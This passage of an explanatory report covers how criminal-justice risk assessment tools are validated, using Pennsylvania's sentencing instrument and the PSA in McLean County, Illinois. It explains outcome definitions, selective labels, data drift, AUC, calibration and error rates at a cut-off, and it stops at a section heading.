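# Validity audits of criminal-justice risk assessment tools, and what they miss when nobody asks how the tools are used

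## Risk assessment tools and the audits that test them

A risk assessment tool, in criminal justice, is a scoring rule that estimates from recorded facts how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. Most of these facts, such as the person's age, current offense and number of earlier convictions, are already in official files. The rule converts them into a number, which places the person in a category such as low, moderate or high risk. Judges, prison staff, parole boards and probation officers in the United States all use such scores. A wrong score can keep someone locked up for months longer, so the agencies that own the tools sometimes ask for a validity audit, in which people from outside the body that built the tool test whether its scores predict what its makers say they predict, and whether they do so fairly.

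### Scores at each stage of a case

Before trial, judges decide whom to release and whom to hold. A2J Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) examines four years in which the Illinois county used a tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at this stage. At sentencing, Oregon judges can consult a Public Safety Checklist. In federal prisons, the Bureau of Prisons' *FSA Cut Points* sort inmates into four risk levels, with different thresholds for men and women. On the general scale, the high level starts at 44 points for men and 50 for women. The Pennsylvania Code's *Parole Guidelines* (2024) call for validated risk tools in decisions about release on parole, and probation offices use scores to decide how closely to supervise each person.

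The harm an error does depends on the stage at which the tool is used. The AI Now Institute (2019), a research group that studies the social effects of AI, pointed out that a tool for sorting probation caseloads makes its forecast after a judge has passed sentence. A mistaken forecast at that stage may mean a few needless meetings with a probation officer, whereas at sentencing it can affect the punishment itself.

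The score is usually only advice. Oregon says its checklist does not specify what sentence the judge should impose. Pennsylvania's parole board keeps its discretion regardless of the tools' predictions.

### Building a points scale

Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument is one tool that produces a risk score. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, the state agency that writes the guidelines judges consult at sentencing, created it.

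According to the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology*, the Commission studied 131,055 people sentenced from 2004 to 2006, early enough to follow each of them for three years. It looked for recidivism, which means reoffending as recorded in a tool's data. Under the adopted definition, in the Code's *Preliminary provisions*, a person recidivates if police in Pennsylvania arrest them for a felony or misdemeanor within three years of their release, or of a sentence served in the community, and the arrest ends in a conviction. Crimes in other states and breaches of supervision rules do not count.

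Staff first compared each factor with the outcome on its own. Then they put the factors together in a logistic regression, a method that estimates the weight of each factor while holding the others constant:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the chance of reoffending, each x is a recorded fact about the person, and each b is the weight that best fits the past cases. Fitting the weights together matters because the factors overlap. Older defendants have had more years to accumulate convictions, so comparing long records with short ones also partly compares older people with younger ones, even though a long record predicts more reoffending and older age predicts less. Makers of points scales usually then replace the fitted weights with small whole numbers that anyone can add up.

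Seven factors went into the Pennsylvania scale:

- age
- gender
- the number of prior convictions
- the types of offense in those convictions
- the type of the current offense
- whether the person has more than one current conviction
- any prior juvenile adjudication, the juvenile court's counterpart of a conviction

The Commission left out both race and county, which many commentators regarded as a stand-in for race. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes a scale from 0 to 18 on which defendants under 21 receive 5 points for age and those over 49 receive none. Age alone can therefore account for more than a quarter of the maximum score. Men receive one point for gender and women receive none.

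A total becomes a category at a cut-off, the score at which a person passes from one risk category to the next. No regression settles where the cut-offs should go. The Commission had once chosen them by weighing false alarms against missed reoffenders. It then voted to put them one standard deviation either side of the average score, which left about 16% of people at each end, and defended the change as a protection against picking cut-offs politically. After an outside review in 2019 it nevertheless raised the upper cut-off from 10 points to 12 to make the high-risk category more accurate. The adopted categories are these:

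| Category | Points | Share of people | Notation on the judge's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | under 5 | about 18% | "Additional Information Recommended" |
| Typical risk | 5 to under 12 | about 78% | none |
| High risk | 12 and over | about 4% | "Additional Information Recommended" |

A person must score below 5 points to be rated low risk on this scale. Being under 21 adds 5 points, so nobody under 21 can be rated low risk, however clean their record.

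### Ten years from mandate to use

The legislature ordered the tool in October 2010, in Act 95. Under the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument* (2019), the Commission "shall adopt" an instrument, while the sentencing court "may use" it to decide whether to order a presentence investigation (PSI), a probation officer's report on a defendant. The law also allows the tool to help identify candidates for alternative sentences, such as drug treatment programs and boot camps.

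Pennsylvania turned to risk assessment because its prisons were crowded. Hyatt, Chanenson and Bergstrom (2011) reported in *Reform in Motion* that the state's prison population was 51,356 in July 2011, about 116% of capacity. They also counted nearly 1,500 people sent to state prison in 2008 for whom the guidelines recommended only community or county jail sentences. They hoped a risk score would help judges identify non-violent defendants they could safely divert. Bergstrom was the executive director of the state's sentencing commission and Chanenson was a member, so the article is good evidence of what the tool's sponsors wanted but much weaker evidence that the tool would achieve it.

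Five published proposals followed between 2015 and 2019. The version in the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018) was far more elaborate than the final one. It had ten scales, nine for different levels of offense seriousness and one for crimes against a person. It counted arrests without convictions, and it gave the judge a summary sheet about the defendant's risk. Public hearings from 2017 to 2019 drew over 100 submissions of testimony, overwhelmingly negative, according to Pruss. Critics said the tool would carry the racial bias of past policing into sentencing, and probation officers said it would add work for departments already short of staff.

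The Commission reduced what judges would see. Bergstrom told WITF, a local public broadcaster, that advocates feared the "labeling" of defendants and its influence on the judge (*Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms*, 2019). The state bar association, which wanted the whole tool rejected, had suggested that if the aim was to get judges more information, they need not see the risk assessments at all. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing took up that idea in its *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019). It replaced the summary sheet with a short notation recommending an "RNR report", a fuller assessment of a person's risk, their needs and the kinds of treatment they are likely to respond to. By the final vote, the notation recommended only "additional information" and named no particular document. The ACLU of Pennsylvania, a civil liberties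 group, called the result "far better than the earlier versions" but still opposed it, as it had opposed all the others.

The Commission adopted the tool in September 2019 by seven votes to two, as the Associated Press' *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* reported. Within days, eleven legislators introduced the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1799* (2019) to repeal the mandate. The mandate is still in the Pennsylvania Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument* (2026). Courts began using the tool on July 1, 2020.

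### From flag to sentence

Courts prepare their guideline forms in a web application, which calculates the risk score from data already in the system, so nobody at the courthouse fills in a questionnaire. For low-risk and high-risk defendants, the application prints the same notation on the form. The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general* states that the judge receives no information on the risk category. The Commission puts the low-risk share at 18% and the high-risk share at 4%, so roughly four in five notations should concern low-risk defendants.

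The flag is meant to prompt the judge to ask for more information, typically a presentence report, which should cover the causes of the person's offending and the treatment or supervision that would suit them. The judge might then choose an alternative sentence. The Commission reasoned that programs combining treatment with supervision work best for people with high risk and high needs, while people with low risk and low needs may be candidates for diversion. The Commission "expressly disavows" any use of the tool to increase punishment.

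Each step needs somebody's cooperation. The judge has to notice the flag and choose to act on it, since the recommendation is advisory. The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* require the court to consider additional information only if someone supplies it. A probation office has to find time to write the report. AI Now warned in 2019 that the reports would not be written without full funding, and Pruss notes that probation departments received no extra resources. The report also has to be useful. The Commission itself had found that judges ordered presentence reports in less than a third of cases, that quality varied by county, and that the reports rarely covered the needs behind a person's offending.

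The tool excludes cases in which drunk driving is the most serious offense and a few others, such as probation revocations. It is less clear whether it covers negotiated pleas, in which the two sides agree on a sentence or a range. The July 2019 proposal excluded them, and the adopted text no longer lists that exception, but Pruss describes the tool as applying only after open pleas and trials. The question matters because a flag can hardly change a sentence that the lawyers have already agreed on.

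A risk flag can change very few sentences. Suppose, for illustration, that judges order an extra report in one of every ten flagged cases, and that one in ten of those reports changes the sentence. The flag then changes the sentence in one of every hundred flagged cases. With about 22% of defendants flagged, that is roughly two sentences in every thousand. A more accurate score would change which defendants are flagged, but it would not by itself make judges order reports in a larger share of flagged cases or make a larger share of those reports change the sentence.

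### What a validity audit tests

*What is Validation*, from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, describes validation as the process of determining how well a tool predicts risk. It gives the example of a developer with records on 1,000 past defendants. The developer builds the scoring rule on a random 500, the development sample, and tests it on the other 500, the validation sample. The split guards against a rule that only fits peculiarities of the cases used to build it. Pennsylvania's Commission tested its final scales on two samples in this way.

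When developers validate their own tool, they have a stake in the result, and they build and test the tool on data from the same place and years. An external audit removes the first problem but may not remove the second. The CSG Justice Center, a policy organization attached to the Council of State Governments, says predictive validity "is not a property" of the instrument itself and asks agencies to test a tool on local data under current practice. The McLean County study did this for the PSA, a tool developed elsewhere, using the county's own records from 2016 to 2020. A2J Lab found "moderate evidence" that the PSA's scales were valid there. The agency that owns a tool often commissions the audit. Pennsylvania's Commission commissioned Carnegie Mellon University to do the 2019 review and supplied the data, so outside reviewers tested the tool on the Commission's own cases from 2004 to 2006.

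Much of an audit comes down to a table with two rows and two columns, which sets what the tool predicted against what happened.

| | Did not reoffend | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| **Classed as low risk** | true negative | false negative |
| **Classed as high risk** | false positive | true positive |

The usual error measures are shares of a row or a column. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend (the left-hand column) whom the tool had classed as high risk. The false negative rate is the share of people who did reoffend (the right-hand column) whom the tool had classed as low risk. Positive predictive value is the share of people classed as high risk (the bottom row) who did reoffend. These measures are easy to confuse. For example, knowing that half the people classed as high risk never reoffended is not enough to work out the false positive rate.

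The false positive rate is calculated only among people who did not have the predicted outcome, and the false negative rate only among people who did, so a change in the relative size of the two groups does not by itself alter either rate. Positive predictive value draws on both groups and therefore depends on the base rate, the share of a population in which the predicted outcome occurs. The Bureau of Justice Assistance gives the example of a guide for picking corn seeds that will grow. If only one seed in ten would grow, a guide that is right about half the seeds it picks is doing well, because random picks would be right only a tenth of the time.

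The table also needs a single cutoff, and Pennsylvania's tool has two. The table that the Commission published in July 2019 splits 45,852 people into two nearly equal groups, so "high risk" covers about half the sample, compared with about 4% in the adopted tool.

Two other measures don't require a cutoff score. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Oregon's explanation of its checklist wrongly says that a useless tool has an AUC of 0, but a tool with that value would rank everyone who reoffended below everyone who did not. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 40% of the people given a 40% risk reoffend. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example,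 halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated tool would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but the predictions would be much too low.

Each of these measures compares a score with a later outcome. None of them records uptake, which is how far decision-makers consult a tool's output and act on it. Pruss found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored the tool. Because a tool's effects depend on what people do with its scores, an audit of the scores alone can't show what those effects are.

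## Choosing the outcome and the data to test against

Before filling in the two-by-two table, an auditor must decide what counts as reoffending and whose records to use. Both decisions can change the result substantially. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing put the average rate of new crimes against a person at 11% in April 2018 and at slightly less than 5% in July 2019. The most likely explanation is that the Commission stopped counting every new arrest and counted only arrests that led to a conviction.

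### What the outcome stands for

Nobody can observe a person's risk of reoffending directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) call such an unobservable quantity a construct and the recorded facts that stand in for it an operationalization. Construct validity is the degree to which the operationalization captures the construct. One of their examples is COMPAS, a commercial risk tool whose makers define recidivism as a new felony or misdemeanor arrest within two years. That definition omits crimes that never lead to an arrest and includes arrests of innocent people.

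One way to test a measure is to see whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this can give "a false sense of security", since COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from other tools that also treat arrests as crimes. It is better to test a measure against a different kind of information. Health researchers did this when they examined a program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. They compared the predictions with the patients' actual health and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs. Black patients had received less care because they had less access to it, so their past bills understated their needs.

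No test can show whether someone has committed a crime the way a medical examination can show whether someone is ill. The closest substitute is to ask people what they have done. Bao, Zhou and colleagues report in *It's COMPASlicated* that adding self-reports makes measures of violence and crime more accurate, though people have reasons to leave things out.

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, suggest asking an agency what it would ask an oracle who could answer any question about the future. The agency then lists the outcomes it has on file and considers for which people those outcomes would differ from the oracle's answer. In their example, the staff of a child-abuse hotline would ask the oracle whether a child will suffer harm in the next year. Their records show whether the child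 was later removed from home, but only for reports that the agency investigated. For every report, the records show whether somebody called the hotline about the child again. But people can call when no harm has occurred, and they are more likely to call about poor families and families of color regardless of the true risk.

A Pennsylvania judge considering an alternative sentence might want to know whether the defendant would do better in drug treatment than in jail. The tool instead predicts whether the defendant will be convicted again. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) raise a similar objection to risk assessment in general in *Interventions over Predictions*. Regression identifies factors that correlate with reoffending, but it doesn't show which of them would reduce reoffending if changed. The Commission can reasonably reply that the score only selects cases for a closer look and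 the presentence report supplies the rest of the information. But then an audit should test whether the flagged defendants are the ones for whom a report helps, which counting later convictions can't do.

### Rearrest, reconviction and missed court dates

A crime can lead to a rearrest only if the police learn of it and identify a suspect. Police record a larger share of crime where they patrol more or stop people more readily. The AI Now Institute gives the example of drug offenses, for which police arrest Black and Latino people at higher rates even though rates of drug use are similar. Some researchers have proposed counting only violent crime because they consider arrests for violence a less biased record, but Bao and colleagues cite evidence that arrest rates for violent offenses also vary with race.

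Policing affects the score as well as the outcome. Someone who lives where police make many arrests is likely to have a longer record, which raises the score, and is also more likely to be caught again. A tool can therefore look accurate partly because it predicts where police will look. Coston and colleagues point out that a model that predicts rearrests accurately may be quite inaccurate at predicting crime.

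Pennsylvania's April 2018 proposal counted any new arrest for a felony or misdemeanor, and any return to state prison for breaking supervision rules (a technical violation). Pruss reports that witnesses at the public hearings called arrest a poor guide to actual crime and said racial profiling affects who gets arrested. The Commission then required a conviction as well, and the Pennsylvania Code lists this change among its steps to reduce the tool's racial impact.

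An invented example shows how much it helps to count reconvictions instead of rearrests. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 1,000 people on probation, and 300 people in each group commit a new crime. In the first neighborhood, police arrest 150 of those 300, along with 50 people on probation who have done nothing. In the second, which has fewer patrols, they arrest 75 of the 300 and nobody else. The rearrest rates are 20% and 7.5%. If the courts convict 60% of the guilty people arrested and clear everyone else, the reconviction rates are 9% and 4.5%. Counting convictions removes the wrongful arrests and reduces the ratio between the two neighborhoods' rates from 2.7 to 2, but the true rate of reoffending is 30% in both. The difference in patrols still affects the data because a conviction requires an arrest.

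AI Now's August 2019 objection therefore applies to reconviction too. AI Now argued that recidivism rates reflect how police and courts treat people, not racial differences in criminal activity. The drug figures support this for drug offenses but don't establish it for burglary or assault. Court records alone aren't enough to determine how much of a racial gap comes from policing and how much from conduct.

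The new definition also depends on decisions by prosecutors and judges. Under the Code, "conviction" includes acceptance into certain diversion programs, so a person can count as a recidivist without a finding of guilt. If prosecutors in one county offer diversion for an offense and those in another drop the charge, the same conduct counts as recidivism only in the first county.

Bao and colleagues point out that people who go back to prison for breaking supervision rules lose the opportunity to be rearrested. Pennsylvania's old definition counted them as failures, but the new one, which drops technical violations, may count them as successes even though they spent part of the three years in prison. An auditor can correct for this by measuring each person's time at liberty, if the data include the dates of every return to custody.

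Before trial, the other common outcome is failure to appear in court. Tool makers often describe it as "flight risk", and preventing flight is one of the few reasons courts accept for holding someone before trial. But most tools count any missed date. In surveys, people who missed court have blamed work, transport and scheduling, which are harder to manage for people with little money. Police influence this outcome less directly than they influence rearrest, mainly by deciding who ends up with a court date. A yes-or-no measure also ignores the hearings the person attended.

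A tool can predict missed court dates accurately and still mislead a judge about whether a defendant is likely to flee. Partnership on AI's *Minimum Requirements for the Responsible Deployment of Criminal Justice Risk Assessment Tools* mentions poor access to transport as one cause of missed dates and notes that a prediction reflecting it need not be statistically wrong. A ride to court or a text-message reminder is a more sensible response to such a prediction than jail.

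### People whose outcome nobody saw

A defendant who stays in jail until trial always appears in court. Nobody learns whether that person would have appeared, or committed a crime, if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes get into the data.

Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants and police rearrest 120 of the 600. The rearrest rate among released defendants is 20%. If a share *q* of the 400 detained defendants would have been rearrested, the rate for the whole group is

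(120 + 400*q*) / 1,000

and everything depends on *q*.

| Assumption about the 400 detained defendants | Rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Same risk as the released defendants (*q* = 20%) | 20% |
| Between 20% and 50% would have been rearrested | 20% to 32% |
| No assumption (*q* anywhere from 0 to 100%) | 12% to 52% |

The middle row looks moderate, but its lower end assumes that judges never detain people who are safer than those they release. That may be false where release depends on cash bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that some people stay in jail because they can't arrange the money, which is not the same as being dangerous.

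Missing outcomes can also make a good tool look bad, as the A2J Lab explains. A tool might rate 100 defendants as high risk, 40 of whom would be rearrested if released. The judge talks to all 100 and detains the 40 who seem most worrying. If 25 of those 40 would have been rearrested, the other 15 are among the 60 the judge releases, and police rearrest them. An audit of the released defendants would then show a 25% rearrest rate for the high-risk group instead of the true 40%, and the gap would be wider if the judge were better at identifying who would be rearrested.

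The most cautious response for auditors is to report bounds like those in the table. This avoids overstating what the data show, but the range may be too wide to use.

A more ambitious method estimates each detained person's outcome from released people with the same age, charge and record. It assumes that the files contain every fact that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) argues that they probably don't, because a judge may respond to a defendant's demeanor, which isn't recorded. If defendants who look responsible are more likely to be released and more likely to return to court, estimates for the detained will be too optimistic. The paper therefore proposes sensitivity analysis, in which the auditor assumes hidden factors of different strengths and recalculates to find how strong one must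 be to change the conclusion.

Judges also differ in how many people they release, and auditors can use this to narrow the range. Suppose the court assigns cases at random, so that a strict judge and a lenient judge see the same mix of defendants. The figures above come from the strict judge's cases. The lenient judge also hears 1,000 cases but releases 800 people, of whom police rearrest 200. Outcomes are now missing for only 200 people. Even with no assumption about those who stayed in jail, the rate for all defendants must lie between 20% and 40%, a range half as wide as the strict judge's 12% to 52%.

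The lenient judge released 200 more people and had 80 more rearrests, which suggests that about 40% of the extra people released were rearrested. Besides random assignment, this estimate requires that the lenient judge would have released everyone the strict judge released, a condition called monotonicity. It also requires that the judge affects rearrest only through the decision to release, and not, for example, by ordering closer supervision. Finally, the measured difference in strictness has to come from the judges themselves. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021) cautions that outside variables may influence measures of leniency. A judge who sits on days when serious cases come in will look stricter than they are.

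None of these methods recovers the missing facts. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) finds that every way of filling them in depends on assumptions nobody can verify. Auditors can at least state which assumptions they made and how much their results change without them.

At sentencing the problem is different, because most people who go to prison are eventually released, and Pennsylvania tracks reoffending for three years from release. But the dataset the Commission gave its outside reviewers included only people released within a three-year follow-up period, so it left out people serving long sentences. The sentence may also have changed the outcome. Barabas and colleagues cite research suggesting that imprisonment can increase later offending by weakening family ties and job prospects. If a man went to prison in 2005 and reoffended after his release, his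 record doesn't show what he would have done on probation, which is the outcome that matters most for a tool meant to find candidates for alternatives to prison.

### The McLean County sample

The A2J Lab had to make all these choices when it validated the PSA in McLean County. It began with 7,796 assessments, each tied to its own court case, and dropped the cases in which the defendant was never free for a full day before the case ended. That left 6,345 cases, about 81% of the total, involving 4,707 people.

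The PSA has two six-point scales and a yes-or-no flag for violence, so there were three outcomes to define:

- **New arrest:** an arrest before the case ended, on a charge that could carry jail or prison time. This happened in 15.5% of cases.
- **New violent arrest:** the same, with a violent charge (5.5%).
- **Failure to appear:** a missed court date in the original case, after which the court issued a bench warrant, an order to arrest the person and bring them in (18.1%).

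Requiring a warrant probably brings the last measure closer to real flight, because it leaves out absences the judge excused, but it also makes the measure depend on how patient the judge is.

The researchers said they knew of no established and principled technique for including people who stayed in jail, and that every earlier pretrial validation they knew of had also left them out. The methods described above had been published, but the Lab's caution is understandable given what they assume. The Lab could still have calculated simple bounds. The rate for all 7,796 cases would be about 13% if none of the 1,451 excluded cases would have led to a new arrest, and about 31% if all of them would have. This range is crude, since some of those cases closed at once and never had a pretrial period, but it gives a sense of how much the exclusion could matter.

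Two other features of the data probably lower the measured rates. The Lab had only county records, so it could miss arrests elsewhere in Illinois. It had asked the Illinois State Police for statewide arrest data, but the request was still awaiting approval five months later. The sample also included anyone released for at least one day, and it counted someone free for a day the same as someone free for a year. Unequal follow-up is a common problem. Bao and colleagues found it in the widely used COMPAS dataset, where the follow-up period differs between people who were rearrested and those who were not. That dataset also includes arrests made after the original case had closed.

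On the cases that remained, outcome rates mostly rose with the scores. New arrests went from 4% at the lowest score to 30% at the highest, and missed court dates from 9.1% to 51.8%. People with the violence flag were arrested for violent offenses at about three times the rate of people without it. The scales did not perform equally well. The new-arrest rate rose by roughly five percentage points with each point on its scale, while the steps on the failure-to-appear scale ranged from 3.2 to 12.9 percentage points. A single factor, a missed court date in the past two years, was more closely correlated with missing court than the full failure-to-appear score was. Results by race and gender were inconclusive. A single verdict of "valid" would have hidden these differences, which is a good reason to follow the Partnership on AI in validating each predicted outcome separately.

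### Old data and other places

Pennsylvania's scale is based on data about people sentenced from 2004 to 2006, fourteen to sixteen years before judges began receiving its flags in July 2020. Some delay is unavoidable, because with a three-year follow-up even the newest complete data are more than three years old, and court cases take time to finish. Pennsylvania's gap is much longer than these reasons explain.

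Over such a period a tool can drift, meaning its predictions fit current cases less and less well. The mix of defendants may change, for example because fewer young people come to court. The link between the recorded facts and the outcome may also change, for example because legislators repeal an offense or police stop pursuing it.

Auditors can partly correct for a changed mix of defendants by reweighting old records. If people under 25 made up 30% of the old sample but make up 15% of today's defendants, each old record of someone under 25 counts as half a record, and every other record counts as about 1.2. Coston and colleagues note that this assumes no unmeasured factor influences both which period a person belongs to and whether the person reoffends. If the link between the facts about defendants and the outcome has changed, reweighting can't correct for it, and auditors need new outcome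 data.

Pennsylvania's data show signs of drift. In the data outside reviewers used in 2019, 33% of people recidivated. A later memo from Carnegie Mellon's Block Center gives a baseline of 18.8% for a new conviction within three years. If the fall is real, the recidivism rates the Commission publishes for each score are now much too high, even if the scores still rank people in the right order. But the two figures may not describe the same population. The Carnegie Mellon University (2022) report behind the memo counts convictions, not people, so a person with several convictions can appear several times. Its offense types also include drunk driving, which the sentencing tool excludes when it is the most serious offense. Because of these differences, the comparison can't replace a new validation, though it is a reason to run one.

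The Pennsylvania Code requires the Commission to revalidate the tool every three years, so the first revalidation would have been due in 2023. The Commission's web page on risk assessment mentions events as late as September 2023, but the latest research it lists on the sentencing tool is from 2019. A revalidation may exist elsewhere, but a judge or defense lawyer would not find it on that page, which is the obvious place to look.

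A tool's accuracy can vary by place as well as over time. It may predict arrests well in one jurisdiction and badly in another because police, prosecutors and public transit differ. This is why some tools are validated locally, as McLean County's was. A tool can pass a statewide test like Pennsylvania's and still predict poorly in individual counties, and small counties may have too few cases for a separate test.

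### Knowledge that is not in the files

An auditor can count assessments, calculate bounds and compare old caseloads with new ones using only the data, but some other choices require facts that people know and databases don't record. For example, a database would show three past arrests the same way for a Black man and a white man, but Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, on how differently she read them there. For a white man, they suggested serious trouble, while for a Black man they suggested only that he had been living in the city, since police arrested Black men all the time for trivial things.

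Defendants know why they missed court. Judges know what made them detain one person and release another with a similar record, and the matching method needs the files to contain those reasons. The court clerk knows whether judges receive cases at random or one judge takes all the domestic violence hearings. Probation officers know when they send someone back to prison for breaking a rule because that is quicker than waiting for a new charge. Only the people who make the decision can say what they would ask the oracle. Coston and colleagues recommend using expert opinion to judge whether an outcome is a good stand-in, and they say that the detailed questions in their scheme still need feedback from stakeholders and practitioners.

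These people's reports are evidence, and an auditor can often check them. If the clerk says cases are assigned to judges at random, defendants' ages, charges and records should be similar from one judge to the next. If defendants say they forget their court dates, the court can send reminders to a randomly chosen half of them and see whether more of that half turn up.

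## Measuring accuracy: ranking, calibration and errors at a cut-off

Once the follow-up period ends, an auditor knows the risk score of each person in the sample and whether that person reoffended. Different ways of comparing the two can give very different impressions of the same tool. In April 2018 the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing reported accuracy rates of around 60% to 85% for its scales, "depending on the measure used and the risk scale in question". The choice of measure alone can produce a spread like that. The Commission's July 2019 results for a single scale yield five percentages that someone could reasonably call its accuracy, ranging from 52% to 85%.

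### Ranking people by risk

To calculate an AUC, the auditor pairs every person who reoffended with every person who did not. A pair counts as 1 if the person who reoffended has the higher score, 0.5 if the scores are equal, and 0 otherwise. The AUC is the average over all pairs. Suppose two people with scores of 10 and 6 reoffended and three people with scores of 7, 6 and 3 did not, which makes six pairs. The 10 is higher than all three scores in the other group, which adds 3. The 6 is lower than the 7, equal to the 6 and higher than the 3, which adds 1.5. The total is 4.5 out of 6, an AUC of 0.75.

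Pennsylvania's Commission used a graphical version of this calculation, which the Pennsylvania Code calls Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) analysis. The analyst takes each possible score as the cut-off and plots the share of reoffenders who score at least that much against the share of non-reoffenders who do. If the score is useless, the two shares are equal at every cut-off, so the points lie on a diagonal with half the graph beneath it. The better the ranking, the more the points bow toward the top left corner and the larger the area beneath them, which is the AUC.

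An AUC summarizes how well a tool ranks people across its whole scale, but a court usually acts on only part of that scale. Two tools can have the same AUC even though one ranks people well near the top, where Pennsylvania's high-risk category is, and the other mainly separates people in the middle.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can also hide a misleading cut-off. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, give the example of a tool that calls people high risk if their predicted chance of reoffending is 50% or more. The tool could separate reoffenders from others moderately well even if 30%, or 70%, of the high-risk group actually reoffended.

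### Comparing predicted and observed rates

Checking calibration tests for that problem. The Bureau of Justice Assistance describes a graph with predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed outcome on the vertical axis. The auditor groups people with the same or similar predictions, calculates the share of each group that reoffended, and plots one point per group. If calibration is perfect, the points fall on a 45-degree line. Points below the line mean the predictions are too high, and points above it mean they are too low.

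Small groups make the points unreliable. If 20 of the 50 people with a given score reoffended, the observed rate is 40%, but the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Predictions of 30% and 50% are both compatible with that result.

The people on the graph should also be different from the people whose records supplied the predictions. Under the Pennsylvania Code, the risk attached to each score is the proportion of people with that score who recidivated in the Commission's development and validation samples. If an auditor plotted those risks against the same samples, the points would fall on the line automatically. To test the predictions, the auditor needs people sentenced later. If Pennsylvania's recidivism rate has fallen, as it appears to have, the points for those people would be well below the line.

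Some studies condense the graph into the ratio of expected to observed reoffenders, which is ideally 1. This ratio can hide large errors that cancel out. Suppose a tool gives 100 people a 10% risk and another 100 a 50% risk, and 30 in each group reoffend. The expected and observed totals are both 60, so the ratio is 1, even though the tool underestimated the first group's risk and overestimated the second's.

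Another summary, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome, counting reoffending as 1 and not reoffending as 0. Lower is better, but the number means little by itself. If a third of people reoffend, assigning everyone a one-in-three risk gives a score of 0.22, so a tool has to score below that to be useful.

Good calibration is not enough either. About 34% of the people in the Commission's 2019 results reoffended. A tool that gave each of them a 34% risk would be perfectly calibrated for that sample, but it would have an AUC of 0.5 and be no help in deciding whose case deserves a closer look.

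### The table of July 2019

To count errors, the auditor has to pick a cut-off and treat everybody above it as predicted to reoffend. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing published these results in July 2019, in its reply to the Carnegie Mellon review:

| | Did not reoffend | Reoffended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classed as low risk** | 19,431 | 3,507 | 22,938 |
| **Classed as high risk** | 10,967 | 11,947 | 22,914 |
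| **Both groups together** | 30,398 | 15,454 | 45,852 |

Of the 22,914 people the tool classed as high risk, 11,947 reoffended, a positive predictive value of 52%. Of the 22,938 it classed as low risk, 19,431 did not reoffend, so 85% of the low-risk predictions were correct. Of the 30,398 people who did not reoffend, the tool had classed 10,967 as high risk, a false positive rate of 36%. Of the 15,454 who did reoffend, it had classed 3,507 as low risk, a false negative rate of 23%. The tool classed 31,378 of the 45,852 people correctly, an overall accuracy of 68%.

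These figures are easier to interpret alongside the results of two methods that use no information about the defendant: tossing a coin for each person, and predicting that nobody will reoffend.

| Measure | Tool | Coin toss | "Nobody reoffends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk predictions that were correct | 52% | 34% | none made |
| Low-risk predictions that were correct | 85% | 66% | 66% |
| False positive rate | 36% | 50% | 0% |
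| False negative rate | 23% | 50% | 100% |
| Overall accuracy | 68% | 50% | 66% |

The tool does better than a coin toss on every line, including the first. Its positive predictive value of 52% is better than chance, even though it is close to 50%, because only 34% of the sample reoffended, so a coin toss would have been right about 34% of the people it picked out.

The tool's overall accuracy is barely better than that of predicting that nobody reoffends. The blanket prediction misses all 15,454 people who reoffended. The tool makes only 980 fewer mistakes in total, missing 3,507 reoffenders and wrongly classing 10,967 other people as high risk. Overall accuracy gives missed reoffenders and false alarms equal weight, but a court may consider one worse than the other.

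One remedy is balanced accuracy, which the A2J Lab included in its validation for McLean County. It averages the percentage of reoffenders and the percentage of non-reoffenders that the tool classifies correctly. In Pennsylvania's table those figures are 77% and 64%, so balanced accuracy is about 71%, compared with 50% for the coin and for the blanket prediction. Balanced accuracy equals the AUC when "low" and "high" are the only scores. The full scale also distinguishes among people within each category, so its AUC is probably somewhat higher than 0.71.

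The wrong comparison can make a tool look better or worse than it is. In *Coin Toss*, Vogt (2020) reported that Pennsylvania's tool would be right about 66% of the time and compared this with 50% for a coin flip. Mark Bergstrom, the Commission's executive director, considered 66% a good result for a tool of this kind. Alicia Carriquiry, a statistics professor at Iowa State University, replied that no drug with such a rating would win approval.

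A coin toss is too weak a comparison. Predicting that nobody reoffends is also right 66% of the time in the 2019 table, though the match may be a coincidence. The drug comparison doesn't work well either, because regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its harms and don't require a fixed percentage of correct predictions. It would be more useful to compare the tool with judges' predictions made without one. Fazel and colleagues cite research in which tools were typically more accurate than unstructured human judgment, but the Pennsylvania table doesn't include judges' predictions.

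### Whether 48% wrong or 77% right

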